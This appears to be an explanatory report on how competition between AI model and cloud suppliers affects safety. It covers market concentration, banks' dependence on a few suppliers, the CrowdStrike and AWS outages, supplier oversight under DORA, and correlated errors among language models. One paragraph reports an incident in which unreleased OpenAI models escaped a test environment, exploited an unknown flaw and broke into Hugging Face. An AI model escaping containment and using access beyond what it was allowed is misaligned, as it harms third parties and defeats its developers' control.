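# Does competition between AI suppliers make deployed AI safer or riskier?

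## What could competition between AI suppliers change about safety?

Many businesses and public bodies now use AI that they did not build. A bank with a customer service chatbot, for example, usually rents the underlying model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may in turn rent the computers that run it. A *supplier* is a company that sells AI models, or the cloud computing they run on, to other organisations. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a supplier's AI in its own products or operations.

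People disagree about how suppliers' competition for deployers affects safety. Some think that more suppliers would make AI safer, because one supplier's failure would not stop everyone and customers could leave a careless supplier. Others think that competition pushes suppliers to cut testing and release too early. The competition authorities of Portugal, France, Britain and Japan have all published reports on the market for large AI models, but according to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), none of them systematically examined how competition and safety interact.

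### Who sells what to whom

The AI industry has four layers. At the bottom, companies such as Nvidia design chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. Cloud companies fill data centres with those chips and rent out the computing power. Model developers use that power to train and run their models. At the top, application companies turn the models into products that a hospital or a law firm can use. One company can work at several layers. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts Google, which has its own cloud, models, applications and app store, with Anthropic, which trains models but largely relies on other firms for computing and distribution.

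Trade between AI organisations is more tangled than a neat stack suggests. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. They call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides something that the other's AI work materially depends on. Competitors are often part of each other's supply chains. For example, OpenAI sells its models through Google's cloud, although Google sells a rival model.

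For safety, the important feature of this network is that rivals at one layer can depend on the same supplier at the layer below. Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data, has worked for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, so a serious error or break-in at Scale could have affected all four. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale, which had also supplied its rivals. There is even less choice further down. When Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they sit, TSMC came first. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main AI chips, at 90 percent in 2023, and the combined share of the three largest cloud companies at 74 percent. Corrigan's cloud figure, from early 2024, is lower, at about two thirds. On either figure, a deployer that buys from two model companies to have a backup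 may still depend on a single data centre.

### How to measure competition

The simplest way to measure competition is to count the rivals. The OECD counted 9 companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. But a count gives a start-up with ten customers the same weight as OpenAI, so economists also look at the market share of the largest few companies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that in late 2025, three companies held 88 percent of the market for language models that businesses call from their own software. The estimate comes from an investor and is probably rough. Both figures could still be right, since a market can have dozens of developers even if three of them make nearly all the sales.

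The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, combines the number of rivals and their sizes in one figure. As the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page sets out, one squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results. Suppose three suppliers have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

A market with a single seller would score 10,000, and one with very many small sellers would score close to zero. American antitrust agencies describe a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines*. The example is more than twice that threshold. The threshold is a matter of judgement. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that under the 2010 guidelines the agencies presumed that a merger was illegal starting at a score of 2,500, and that they lowered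 the figure to 1,800 in 2023.

Some authors write shares as fractions, which puts the index on a scale from 0 to 1 (ProMarket, 2024). The example then scores 0.38. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives about 2.6, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

Cen and colleagues report an HHI of 0.036 for AI models and 0.054 for chips and computing, or 360 and 540 in the antitrust agencies' units. These figures shouldn't be compared with the agencies' 1,800 threshold, because they are based on publicly reported relationships between companies instead of revenue, and Cen and colleagues expect that revenue would show more concentration. The figures are still useful for comparing layers, and they show that computing is more concentrated than models. Cen and colleagues also find that concentration is rising over time, but not all of their measures support this. The share of relationships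 held by the top tenth of companies has gone up since the end of 2023, and so has a standard index of inequality between companies. But the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same HHI has also drifted up, which points towards less concentration.

None of these measures captures *substitutability*, meaning how quickly and cheaply a deployer can replace one supplier with another. Two markets can both score 3,800 even if switching takes an afternoon in one and a year of rebuilding software and retraining staff in the other. Choi and colleagues point out that AI agents make leaving harder as they learn a user's habits and preferences, since a new supplier's agent has to start again. Substitutability probably matters more for safety than market share does, because a backup supplier is little help during an outage if the deployer cannot switch to it before the outage ends.

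### What "safer" can mean

People who argue about competition and safety often have different things in mind, and at least three of them are worth keeping apart.

One thing competition could change is the quality of each product. A supplier's *safety margin* is the testing, safeguards and delay it adds beyond what it needs to make a sale. Competition increases this margin if it leads suppliers to spend an extra month looking for dangerous behaviour before a release, and reduces it if it leads them to cut a month of that work.

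Competition could also affect continuity of service across the economy. In July 2024 a failure at CrowdStrike, a computer security company, disabled systems in airports, hospitals and government agencies, and Corrigan cites it as a warning about relying on a few companies. Even a careful supplier's product fails now and then, and if everybody uses it, everybody stops at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British financial regulation, describes how concentration turns individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability. Each bank may be right to pick the best model, but the banks then all depend on the same one.

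The last is the risk of harm to everyone, including people who never chose the supplier or its product. A model that helps criminals break into computers endangers the customers of careful suppliers as much as anyone else.

Competition could easily improve one aspect of safety and worsen another. If a whole economy depends on one supplier, a single outage could bring it to a standstill, even if that supplier tests its models for months. With ten suppliers, the others might be able to cover for any that went down, but one of the ten might release a model that helps people build weapons.

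Harm to outsiders is a separate problem. It is an *externality*, the economists' term for a harm or benefit of a company's choice that falls on others and does not affect the company's profit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, give the example of AI-generated intimate images, where the harm falls on the victims and not on the developer. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Choi and colleagues define the harm externality as the gap between the damage to society and the part for which the company is liable. If a failure would cost society $1 billion and the courts would make the supplier pay $100 million, the externality is $900 million. A supplier that considers only its liability will then choose its safety margin as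 if the failure were a tenth as bad as it is.

A supplier with no rivals has this gap too, so competition does not create it. There is also an opposite gap, because customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it, and that can make a company slower to release it than society would like. Competition can change how much money and time a supplier is able to spend on precautions that its customers do not pay for.

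A deployer that keeps a second supplier for continuity gets much less protection if both suppliers have the same weaknesses. *Correlated failure* means that suppliers fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. An obvious cause is a shared cloud company, and a less obvious one is that suppliers build their models in similar ways from similar data. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models seem to process information alike and may therefore share vulnerabilities. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* extends the concern to ordinary mistakes. When thousands of people make decisions, their errors vary and partly cancel out, but a few similar models may all make the same error in the same case.

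### The two arguments

Corrigan argues for competition because the American AI industry risks becoming a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. A wider range of suppliers would spread the risk. Competition also keeps large companies from growing complacent, and one can add that a deployer able to switch suppliers can punish one that gets careless. The strongest form of the argument applies even if every supplier behaves well, because any supplier's systems can fail, and hospitals, banks and governments should not all stop working when that happens.

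Corrigan's argument, though, supports adding suppliers only if they differ from the existing ones. He notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all pursued ever-larger language models for years. A seventh company doing the same would add little variety.

One of Corrigan's historical examples also suggests how monopoly could make AI safer. When AT&T had a monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States, it invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept them off the market because it feared for its existing business. Corrigan counts this as a drawback of monopoly, and for answering machines it surely was. But a company secure enough to hold back a new product can also hold back an AI model that did badly in its safety tests.

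The case against competition starts with the pressure to release early. Bengio and colleagues point out that a supplier that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not, and they see the same pressure between countries. The loss can last if there is a *first-mover advantage*, meaning extra market share or profit for whoever releases before its rivals. Every supplier might prefer that all of them test for longer, but each might still cut its own tests because it expects the others to. Economists call this a *race to the bottom*. The OECD finds that developers offering the best performance for a given price tend to hold that position for only a few months, so a two-month delay for testing would use up a good part of the lead.

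In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues list competitive pressure among market failures. Under institutional problems, they also warn that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread across those sectors. The 2025 edition had a separate section on concentration and single points of failure, and its authors found little research on how to predict or prevent them. The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations, including on whether governments should seek more suppliers or fewer.

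### Harms that need every supplier to fail, and harms that need only one

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of harm. An extra supplier helps with outages, since a deployer that can switch to a backup in time has to stop work only when both suppliers are down. But a single dangerous release is enough to cause harm. In a July 2026 incident that Cen and colleagues found in 35 documents, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, discovered a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. However careful Anthropic or Google may have been that month, their care could not have protected Hugging Face.

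Suppose each supplier has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent. Going from one supplier to three cuts the chance that all of them fail from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, but raises the chance that at least one fails from 10 percent to about 27 percent.

This calculation holds each supplier's chance of failure fixed, but the two sides disagree about how competition affects that chance. The 27 percent falls if competition makes suppliers more careful and rises if it makes them less careful. Three suppliers are less likely than one to produce a dangerous release only if each lowers its own risk below about 3.5 percent, roughly a third of the lone supplier's. So for harms that need only one failure, supporters of competition need to show that it makes each supplier much safer, or give a reason to think that a single supplier would be especially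 careless.

Both effects are smaller when suppliers' failures are correlated. If three suppliers each have a 10 percent chance of failing and always fail in the same circumstances, the chance that all fail and the chance that at least one fails are both 10 percent, the same as with one supplier. Similar models are therefore less useful to a deployer that wants a backup, but their similarity also means that additional suppliers add less risk of a dangerous release.

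Competition between AI suppliers can limit how widely one model's fault spreads, even when it doesn't reduce the expected number of errors. If one supplier's model screens job applicants for every employer and wrongly rejects certain people, every employer rejects them. If three independent suppliers each serve a third of employers, and each is as likely to have such a fault as the single supplier was, the expected number of wrong rejections stays the same. But an applicant rejected by one model can still be hired by an employer that uses another, and all employers are much less likely to make the same mistake at once.

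## How dependent are banks on a few cloud and AI suppliers?

Banks are a good place to check how far AI deployers depend on the same suppliers, because financial regulators have asked them about it for years. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, have surveyed the industry's use of AI four times since 2019. They published the latest results on 26 October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside companies supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, meaning very important to the business, up from 35 percent in 2024, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

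### What British firms report

The 2026 figures below come from Wraight and from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Most of the 2024 figures come from the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). A third-party system is one that an outside company supplies.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
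| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material systems as a share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party share of highly material systems | 35% | 53% |
| Top three suppliers' share of reported cloud relationships | 73% | 79% |

Wraight notes that the number of highly material systems has risen since 2024, even though their share of the total has fallen (third row). Outside companies also supply a larger share of these systems, so the number of highly material third-party systems must have grown by more than half (53 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.5).

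Third-party systems also became more important relative to in-house ones. In 2026 they made up 39 percent of all systems but 53 percent of the highly material ones, so a third-party system was about 1.8 times as likely to be highly material as one a firm built itself. In 2024 the ratio was 1.1.

The comparison between years is rough. Only 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey. DIGIT reports that the regulators cautioned against direct comparisons because the respondents and the scope had changed. The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43 percent of all systems, so a few large banks could change the percentages substantially by classifying their systems differently.

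The cloud figures need similar care because they count relationships. A small experiment on Amazon's cloud could count as much as a bank's main payment system. The 2026 figure also covers "cloud and compute", which may explain part of the six-point rise. Still, three companies had about three quarters of the relationships in both years.

Model supply was less concentrated than cloud supply in 2024. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of the model suppliers that firms named, and the top three data suppliers for 33 percent of the data suppliers. But the share for models had risen from 18 percent in 2022, so firms were quickly converging on the same few developers.

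Firms also know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight reports that 77 percent of respondents had deep knowledge of their internal systems, but only 24 percent had it for third-party ones, and that 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum of regulators and industry, add that firms know little about when and how a supplier changes its model. An update could change the behaviour of many banks' systems on the same day without causing an outage.

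### Which models and clouds financial firms use

For its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, asked financial firms, technology vendors and regulators around the world which suppliers they used. Among the financial firms, 76 percent reported using OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's, 35 percent Anthropic's and 15 percent those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

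The shares for OpenAI and Google, 76 and 57 percent, add up to 133 percent, so at least a third of the firms must use both. This is more diversity than the British top-three shares might suggest, but using several suppliers doesn't guarantee a backup. If a bank uses OpenAI's model to write software and Google's to summarise documents, one of the two jobs stops when either supplier fails.

For cloud computing, 46 percent of the firms used Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the three largest clouds together served more than 80 percent. AWS had a larger share among the vendors, at 55 percent. A bank that runs its own systems on Microsoft's cloud can therefore still lose a service when AWS fails, if one of its vendors relies on AWS. Regulators share some of this dependence. CCAF found that 48 percent of them used OpenAI's models, though 46 percent used no cloud at all.

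### When using a supplier becomes a risk to the system

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, distinguishes several aspects of dependence that market share alone does not separate. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) starts with *criticality*. A service is critical to a bank if its failure could seriously impair the bank's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet legal obligations. The report also considers concentration, meaning how many firms rely on one supplier or a few, and substitutability.

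None of these necessarily threatens the financial system by itself, but together they can. If every bank bought its spelling checker from the same company, the market would be highly concentrated, but a failure would do little damage. If one small bank could not operate without a particular fraud-detection model, the model would be critical only to that bank. But if most banks checked payments for fraud with one supplier's model, and replacing it took months, a single failure could hold up payments across the country.

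Generative AI does not yet seem critical to banks. The FSB found that financial firms made limited use of it for critical functions. The British survey a year later suggests the same, even though AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, had become common. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80 percent had deployed agents, but only 2 percent had given any of them broad autonomy, DIGIT reports. No more than 9 percent used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. If OpenAI went offline for a day, most banks would probably work more slowly but keep processing payments. A cloud failure would be more serious because many banks run core systems in the cloud.

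However, some dependence does not appear in any bank's records. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Apparently enough investors used ChatGPT for its outages to have a measurable effect on the market.

To track all this, the FSB proposes indicators for each part of the risk:

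- For criticality, regulators could keep registers of critical AI services and look at which suppliers appear in banks' recovery plans.
- For concentration, they could count the critical services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected ones, and measure market shares in models, chips, cloud computing and data.
- For substitutability, they could compare the price and performance of rival services, and estimate what a switch would cost and how long it would take.

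Another indicator is the share of the financial sector's assets held by firms that rely on outside AI for critical operations. It would distinguish a supplier that serves a hundred tiny firms from one that serves the five biggest banks.

Much of the information needed to judge how dependent banks are on cloud and AI suppliers does not exist yet. The FSB received 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected AI monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Many asked firms whether they used outside AI, but few asked how critical it was, and those few tended to rely on the firms' own assessments. Banks also differ in how they classify models they bought and then adapted, with some calling them third-party and others calling them internal.

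The most serious gap is in substitutability, because the FSB found little evidence that authorities examine it in depth. Without that analysis, regulators can tell that banks share a supplier, but not whether a rival could take over if that supplier failed.

In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), which raises the same concern. As EconoTimes reported in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper concludes that AI can expose banks and asset managers to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. If one bank uses a model for credit scoring and another uses the same model for fraud detection, both would lose it in the same outage. The paper also considers banks' exposure through other businesses, which matters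 because a bank that uses no AI can still lend to companies that do. It calls for better data and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which contains the paper, also warns that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" adds to operational risk for companies and public authorities. In December 2025, the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, listed concentration and the uniformity of models among the features of AI that could amplify a crisis.

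These warnings repeat an older debate about the cloud. In December 2019 the Financial Stability Board saw no immediate threat to financial stability from financial firms' reliance on cloud services. It thought that large cloud companies could make individual firms more resilient, but that a failure at one cloud company could affect many firms at once. In February 2023 the US Treasury saw benefits for security and resilience, but worried that banks got too little information from cloud companies and had little bargaining power over contracts in such a concentrated market. Both reports appeared before the two best-known failures of a shared supplier.

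### CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers that ran its security software. The software works deep inside Windows to spot attackers, and an error at that level can crash the whole machine. The software tried to read data that wasn't there, Windows crashed, and many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the machines that had already crashed still did not work. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and it took about ten days before CrowdStrike could report that 99 percent of its Windows installations were running again. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an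 insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, of which banks lost more than $1 billion.

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 began in northern Virginia, where Amazon has one of its largest groups of data centres. Two automated processes that maintained the internet address of a database service interfered with each other and left the address blank. The database was still running, but other programs could not find it. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but by then the fault had spread to other services, including the one that starts new virtual servers, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

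Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the AI search company Perplexity all had problems. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts, although the fault was in Virginia. A fault there can affect services this far away partly because some of Amazon's worldwide functions depend on its Virginia data centres, so a bank can choose servers in London and still rely on Virginia without knowing it.

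### How regulators oversee suppliers directly

Financial regulators have traditionally dealt with suppliers through the banks that use them. If a bank's supplier fails, the bank is responsible for having chosen it and for having no backup. But a bank can't see how many others depend on the same supplier, and most banks have little power to make Amazon or Microsoft change anything. The EU and the UK have therefore given regulators powers to directly oversee *critical third parties*, the suppliers that a large number of financial firms depend on.

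The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. The three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, combine these registers and look for suppliers whose failure would disrupt many important firms and whose services are hard to replace. One of the three authorities then becomes the lead overseer of each supplier they designate.

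The lead overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to provide information or submit to an investigation, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using its service.

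The authorities designated the first 19 suppliers in November 2025. They include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and several telecoms, data centre and consulting companies. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier for oversight if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any supplier when AWS failed that October. It has since designated four companies, which Wraight lists as the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight was due to start on 13 July 2026, and on that day PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026) described cloud companies as facing direct scrutiny.

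A designated supplier must identify the people and systems its most important services depend on, test whether it could keep those services running through a severe disruption, and report serious incidents to regulators and customers. Regulators can give it directions and, in an extreme case, prohibit it from serving financial firms. Banks must still do their own due diligence and contingency planning.

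Neither the British list nor the first EU list names OpenAI, although about three quarters of the financial firms in CCAF's survey used its models. This omission matters less because banks can buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's through Amazon's or Google's. But the British regime focuses on resilience, and most of its requirements apply only to services whose disruption could threaten the financial system. If a model stays online but gives every bank the same bad credit assessment, its service has not been disrupted in that sense.

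Both regimes largely accept banks' dependence on a few suppliers. They try to make those suppliers safer, whereas competition policy would try to add new ones.

### Would more suppliers mean fewer incidents?

The surveys show that banks depend on a few suppliers, but they don't compare incident rates between banks that share a supplier and banks that don't, so they can't show whether adding suppliers would prevent failures. In Wraight's article, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warns that when the same companies serve thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system." His warning is a good reason to worry about how far a failure spreads, but it isn't evidence about how often failures happen.

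The two outages also give competition less support than people often suppose. CrowdStrike had plenty of rivals in 2024 but still sent out a bad file, and a second security supplier could not have restarted the computers that CrowdStrike had crashed. The rivals did limit the spread, since machines that used other security software kept working. Having several suppliers therefore helped the economy as a whole, but it does little for customers of the one that failed.

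During the AWS outage, Microsoft's and Google's clouds were both available, but most of Amazon's customers could not switch to them within the day because they had built their software around Amazon's services and kept their data there. A fourth or fifth large cloud would not have helped these customers, because they could not have switched to it in time either.

Banks' technology failed regularly long before they moved from their own systems to shared cloud suppliers. In 2018 the British bank TSB transferred its customers to a new computer system and locked up to 1.9 million of them out of their accounts, some for weeks. In March 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures from nine large banks and building societies showing at least 803 hours of outages in just over two years, or about 41 hours per institution per year. Some of these failures began with outside suppliers,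 so the figure doesn't measure in-house systems alone, but it suggests that the alternative to a shared cloud is far from perfect.

A large cloud company can afford specialist security teams and spare data centres in several countries, but a small bank cannot. The FSB accepts that well-resourced suppliers can improve cyber security and resilience. So concentration could reduce banks' total downtime, even while it makes more of their outages happen at the same time.

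Suppose ten banks run their own systems, and each is down for 40 hours a year at different times, for a total of 400 bank-hours. If they all move to one cloud that fails for 10 hours a year, the total falls to 100 bank-hours, but all ten banks are down at once. The shared cloud is still better unless an hour lost in a joint outage does more than four times as much harm as an hour lost alone. That ratio is probably close to one for an office chatbot. It could be well above four for payments, because customers of a failed bank can normally use another bank's card, but not in a joint outage. None of the FSB's proposed indicators would measure this ratio directly.

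Now suppose that five of the banks move to a second cloud. If it also fails for 10 hours a year, at different times from the first, the total loss stays at 100 bank-hours but only half the banks stop at once, which is a clear improvement. If the new cloud fails for 30 hours, however, the total loss doubles to 200 bank-hours. The case for more suppliers therefore depends on whether the new ones are nearly as reliable as the old ones, and on how much worse joint outages are than separate ones.

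Large suppliers can still have poor security. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the US State and Commerce departments, among other organisations. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in, and called the company's security culture inadequate. A large supplier is also a more valuable target, because one stolen key can open many customers' accounts.

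Adding suppliers helps an individual bank only up to a point. The FSB warns that a firm with too many may struggle to manage the complexity of its systems. A bank that keeps a live copy of its systems on two clouds has to secure both, train staff on both and test the switch between them. If it skips the testing, it pays for two suppliers and may still be unable to move when one fails.

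## If one AI supplier fails, do the others keep working?

A bank gains little from paying for two AI suppliers if both fail on the same day. The chance of this depends on how often each supplier fails and how strongly their failures are correlated. Researchers have measured this correlation for one kind of failure, wrong answers, but they disagree about how to interpret the results.

### The arithmetic of a backup

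Take two suppliers that are each down for a fraction p of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for p² of the time. If the failures have a correlation of r, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the two always fail together, the fraction of time that both are down is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

When p is 1 percent, a single supplier is down for about 88 hours a year. Two suppliers that fail independently are both down for 0.01 percent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both are down for about 0.3 percent of the time, or 27 hours a year. The backup still removes most of the downtime, but about thirty times as much remains as if the failures were independent.

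When the first supplier is down, the chance that the backup is also down is p + r(1 − p), which is the formula divided by p. If failures are rare, this is close to r. So with a correlation of 0.3, the backup will be down about three in every ten times the deployer needs it.

For more than two suppliers, researchers often use the effective number of independent suppliers:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the actual number of suppliers. The formula comes from averaging estimates. It gives the number of independent estimates whose average would be as accurate as the average of N estimates with correlated errors. At a correlation of 0.3, two suppliers count as 1.5 independent ones, ten count as 2.7, and no number of suppliers can count as more than 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3).

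The effective number is useful when a deployer combines several models' answers, but the first formula is the right one for outages because the effective number overstates how much a backup helps. If two suppliers were equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, both would be down together less than 0.1 percent of the time, not 0.3 percent.

The first formula also shows when a less careful second supplier stops being useful. Suppose a lone supplier would fail 1 percent of the time, and competition makes both it and its new rival less reliable. The last column below gives the failure rate at which the two would fail together as often as the lone supplier would have failed by itself.

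| Correlation | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time | At least one fails, if each fails 1% of the time | Failure rate at which the second supplier stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.99% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 1.69% | 3.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 1.40% | 1.65% |
| 0.8 | 0.80% | 1.20% | 1.25% |

Suppose a single supplier would fail 1 percent of the time, and competition between two suppliers makes each more likely to fail. If their failures are independent, a deployer is better off using both until each supplier's failure rate reaches 10 percent. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, the second supplier stops helping once each rate reaches about 1.65 percent.

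When any one supplier can cause a harm, adding a second supplier raises the risk even if competition changes neither supplier's behaviour. If the correlation between their failures is 0.6, the chance of at least one failure rises from 1 percent with one supplier to 1.4 percent with two. If competition also raises each supplier's failure rate to 1.65 percent, the chance is 2.3 percent. To keep the chance at 1 percent, competition would have to lower each supplier's failure rate to about 0.72 percent.

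The correlation may differ between the two kinds of harm. Two suppliers that rent the same data centre may go offline together even if their models share no weaknesses. The calculation also treats the correlation, r, as fixed, though it can affect how early suppliers release their models.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Software engineers faced correlated failures long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program for the same job, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. Airbus used a version of it for the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, where two separately written programs checked each other. The case for the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

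In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a program they trusted.

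Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes came from students at both universities. Some programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, and more than one student forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results once a computer rounds the numbers. The students hadn't copied each other; they made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong.

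The experiment is best known as evidence against assuming that programs fail independently, but its data also show that a backup can be very valuable. On average, a program failed about 700 times in the million cases, while a pair of programs failed together about 13 times. A second program therefore cut failures by a factor of more than 50, provided the system could tell which of the two was right. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They also noted that their result might not extend to other programs.

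Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. Nobody can run enough tests to see how often such rare failures coincide. The same applies to catastrophic AI failures. If each supplier would cause one disaster in fifty years, a decade without two simultaneous disasters is almost no evidence about whether their failures are correlated.

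### How often do language models make the same mistake?

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

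These percentages can't be used as r in the backup formula, because they count only the questions that both models got wrong. A third test by Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring r. Twenty models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers used human ratings as the correct answers. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This is high, but fit is subjective, so some "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human raters.

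Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a model picked at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants at random instead, only about 0.3 percent would have got none (0.75²⁰). Some of the rejected applicants were probably poor candidates, so shared mistakes don't explain all of the difference.

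Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, as more accurate models shared more of their errors even when different companies had built them. Deployers who choose the two best models are therefore likely to get a pair that shares more of its errors. Competition may also fail to produce variety, because suppliers compete partly on accuracy. Even so, the best models may fail together less often than weaker ones because they make fewer errors in total.

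In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) directly measured the correlation between AI models' forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and stayed about as high when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and concludes that the three models work like a single forecaster with some random noise.

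That conclusion is too strong, because some of the correlation comes from how Spiro defined an error. An error was the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two people know nothing about any of the events and both answer 40 percent every time. Their errors are identical, so the correlation is 1, even though neither has influenced the other. However, the models did share some avoidable ignorance. On a standard measure of forecasting error, the best model's error was 0.161, while that of the human crowd on the forecasting site was 0.084.

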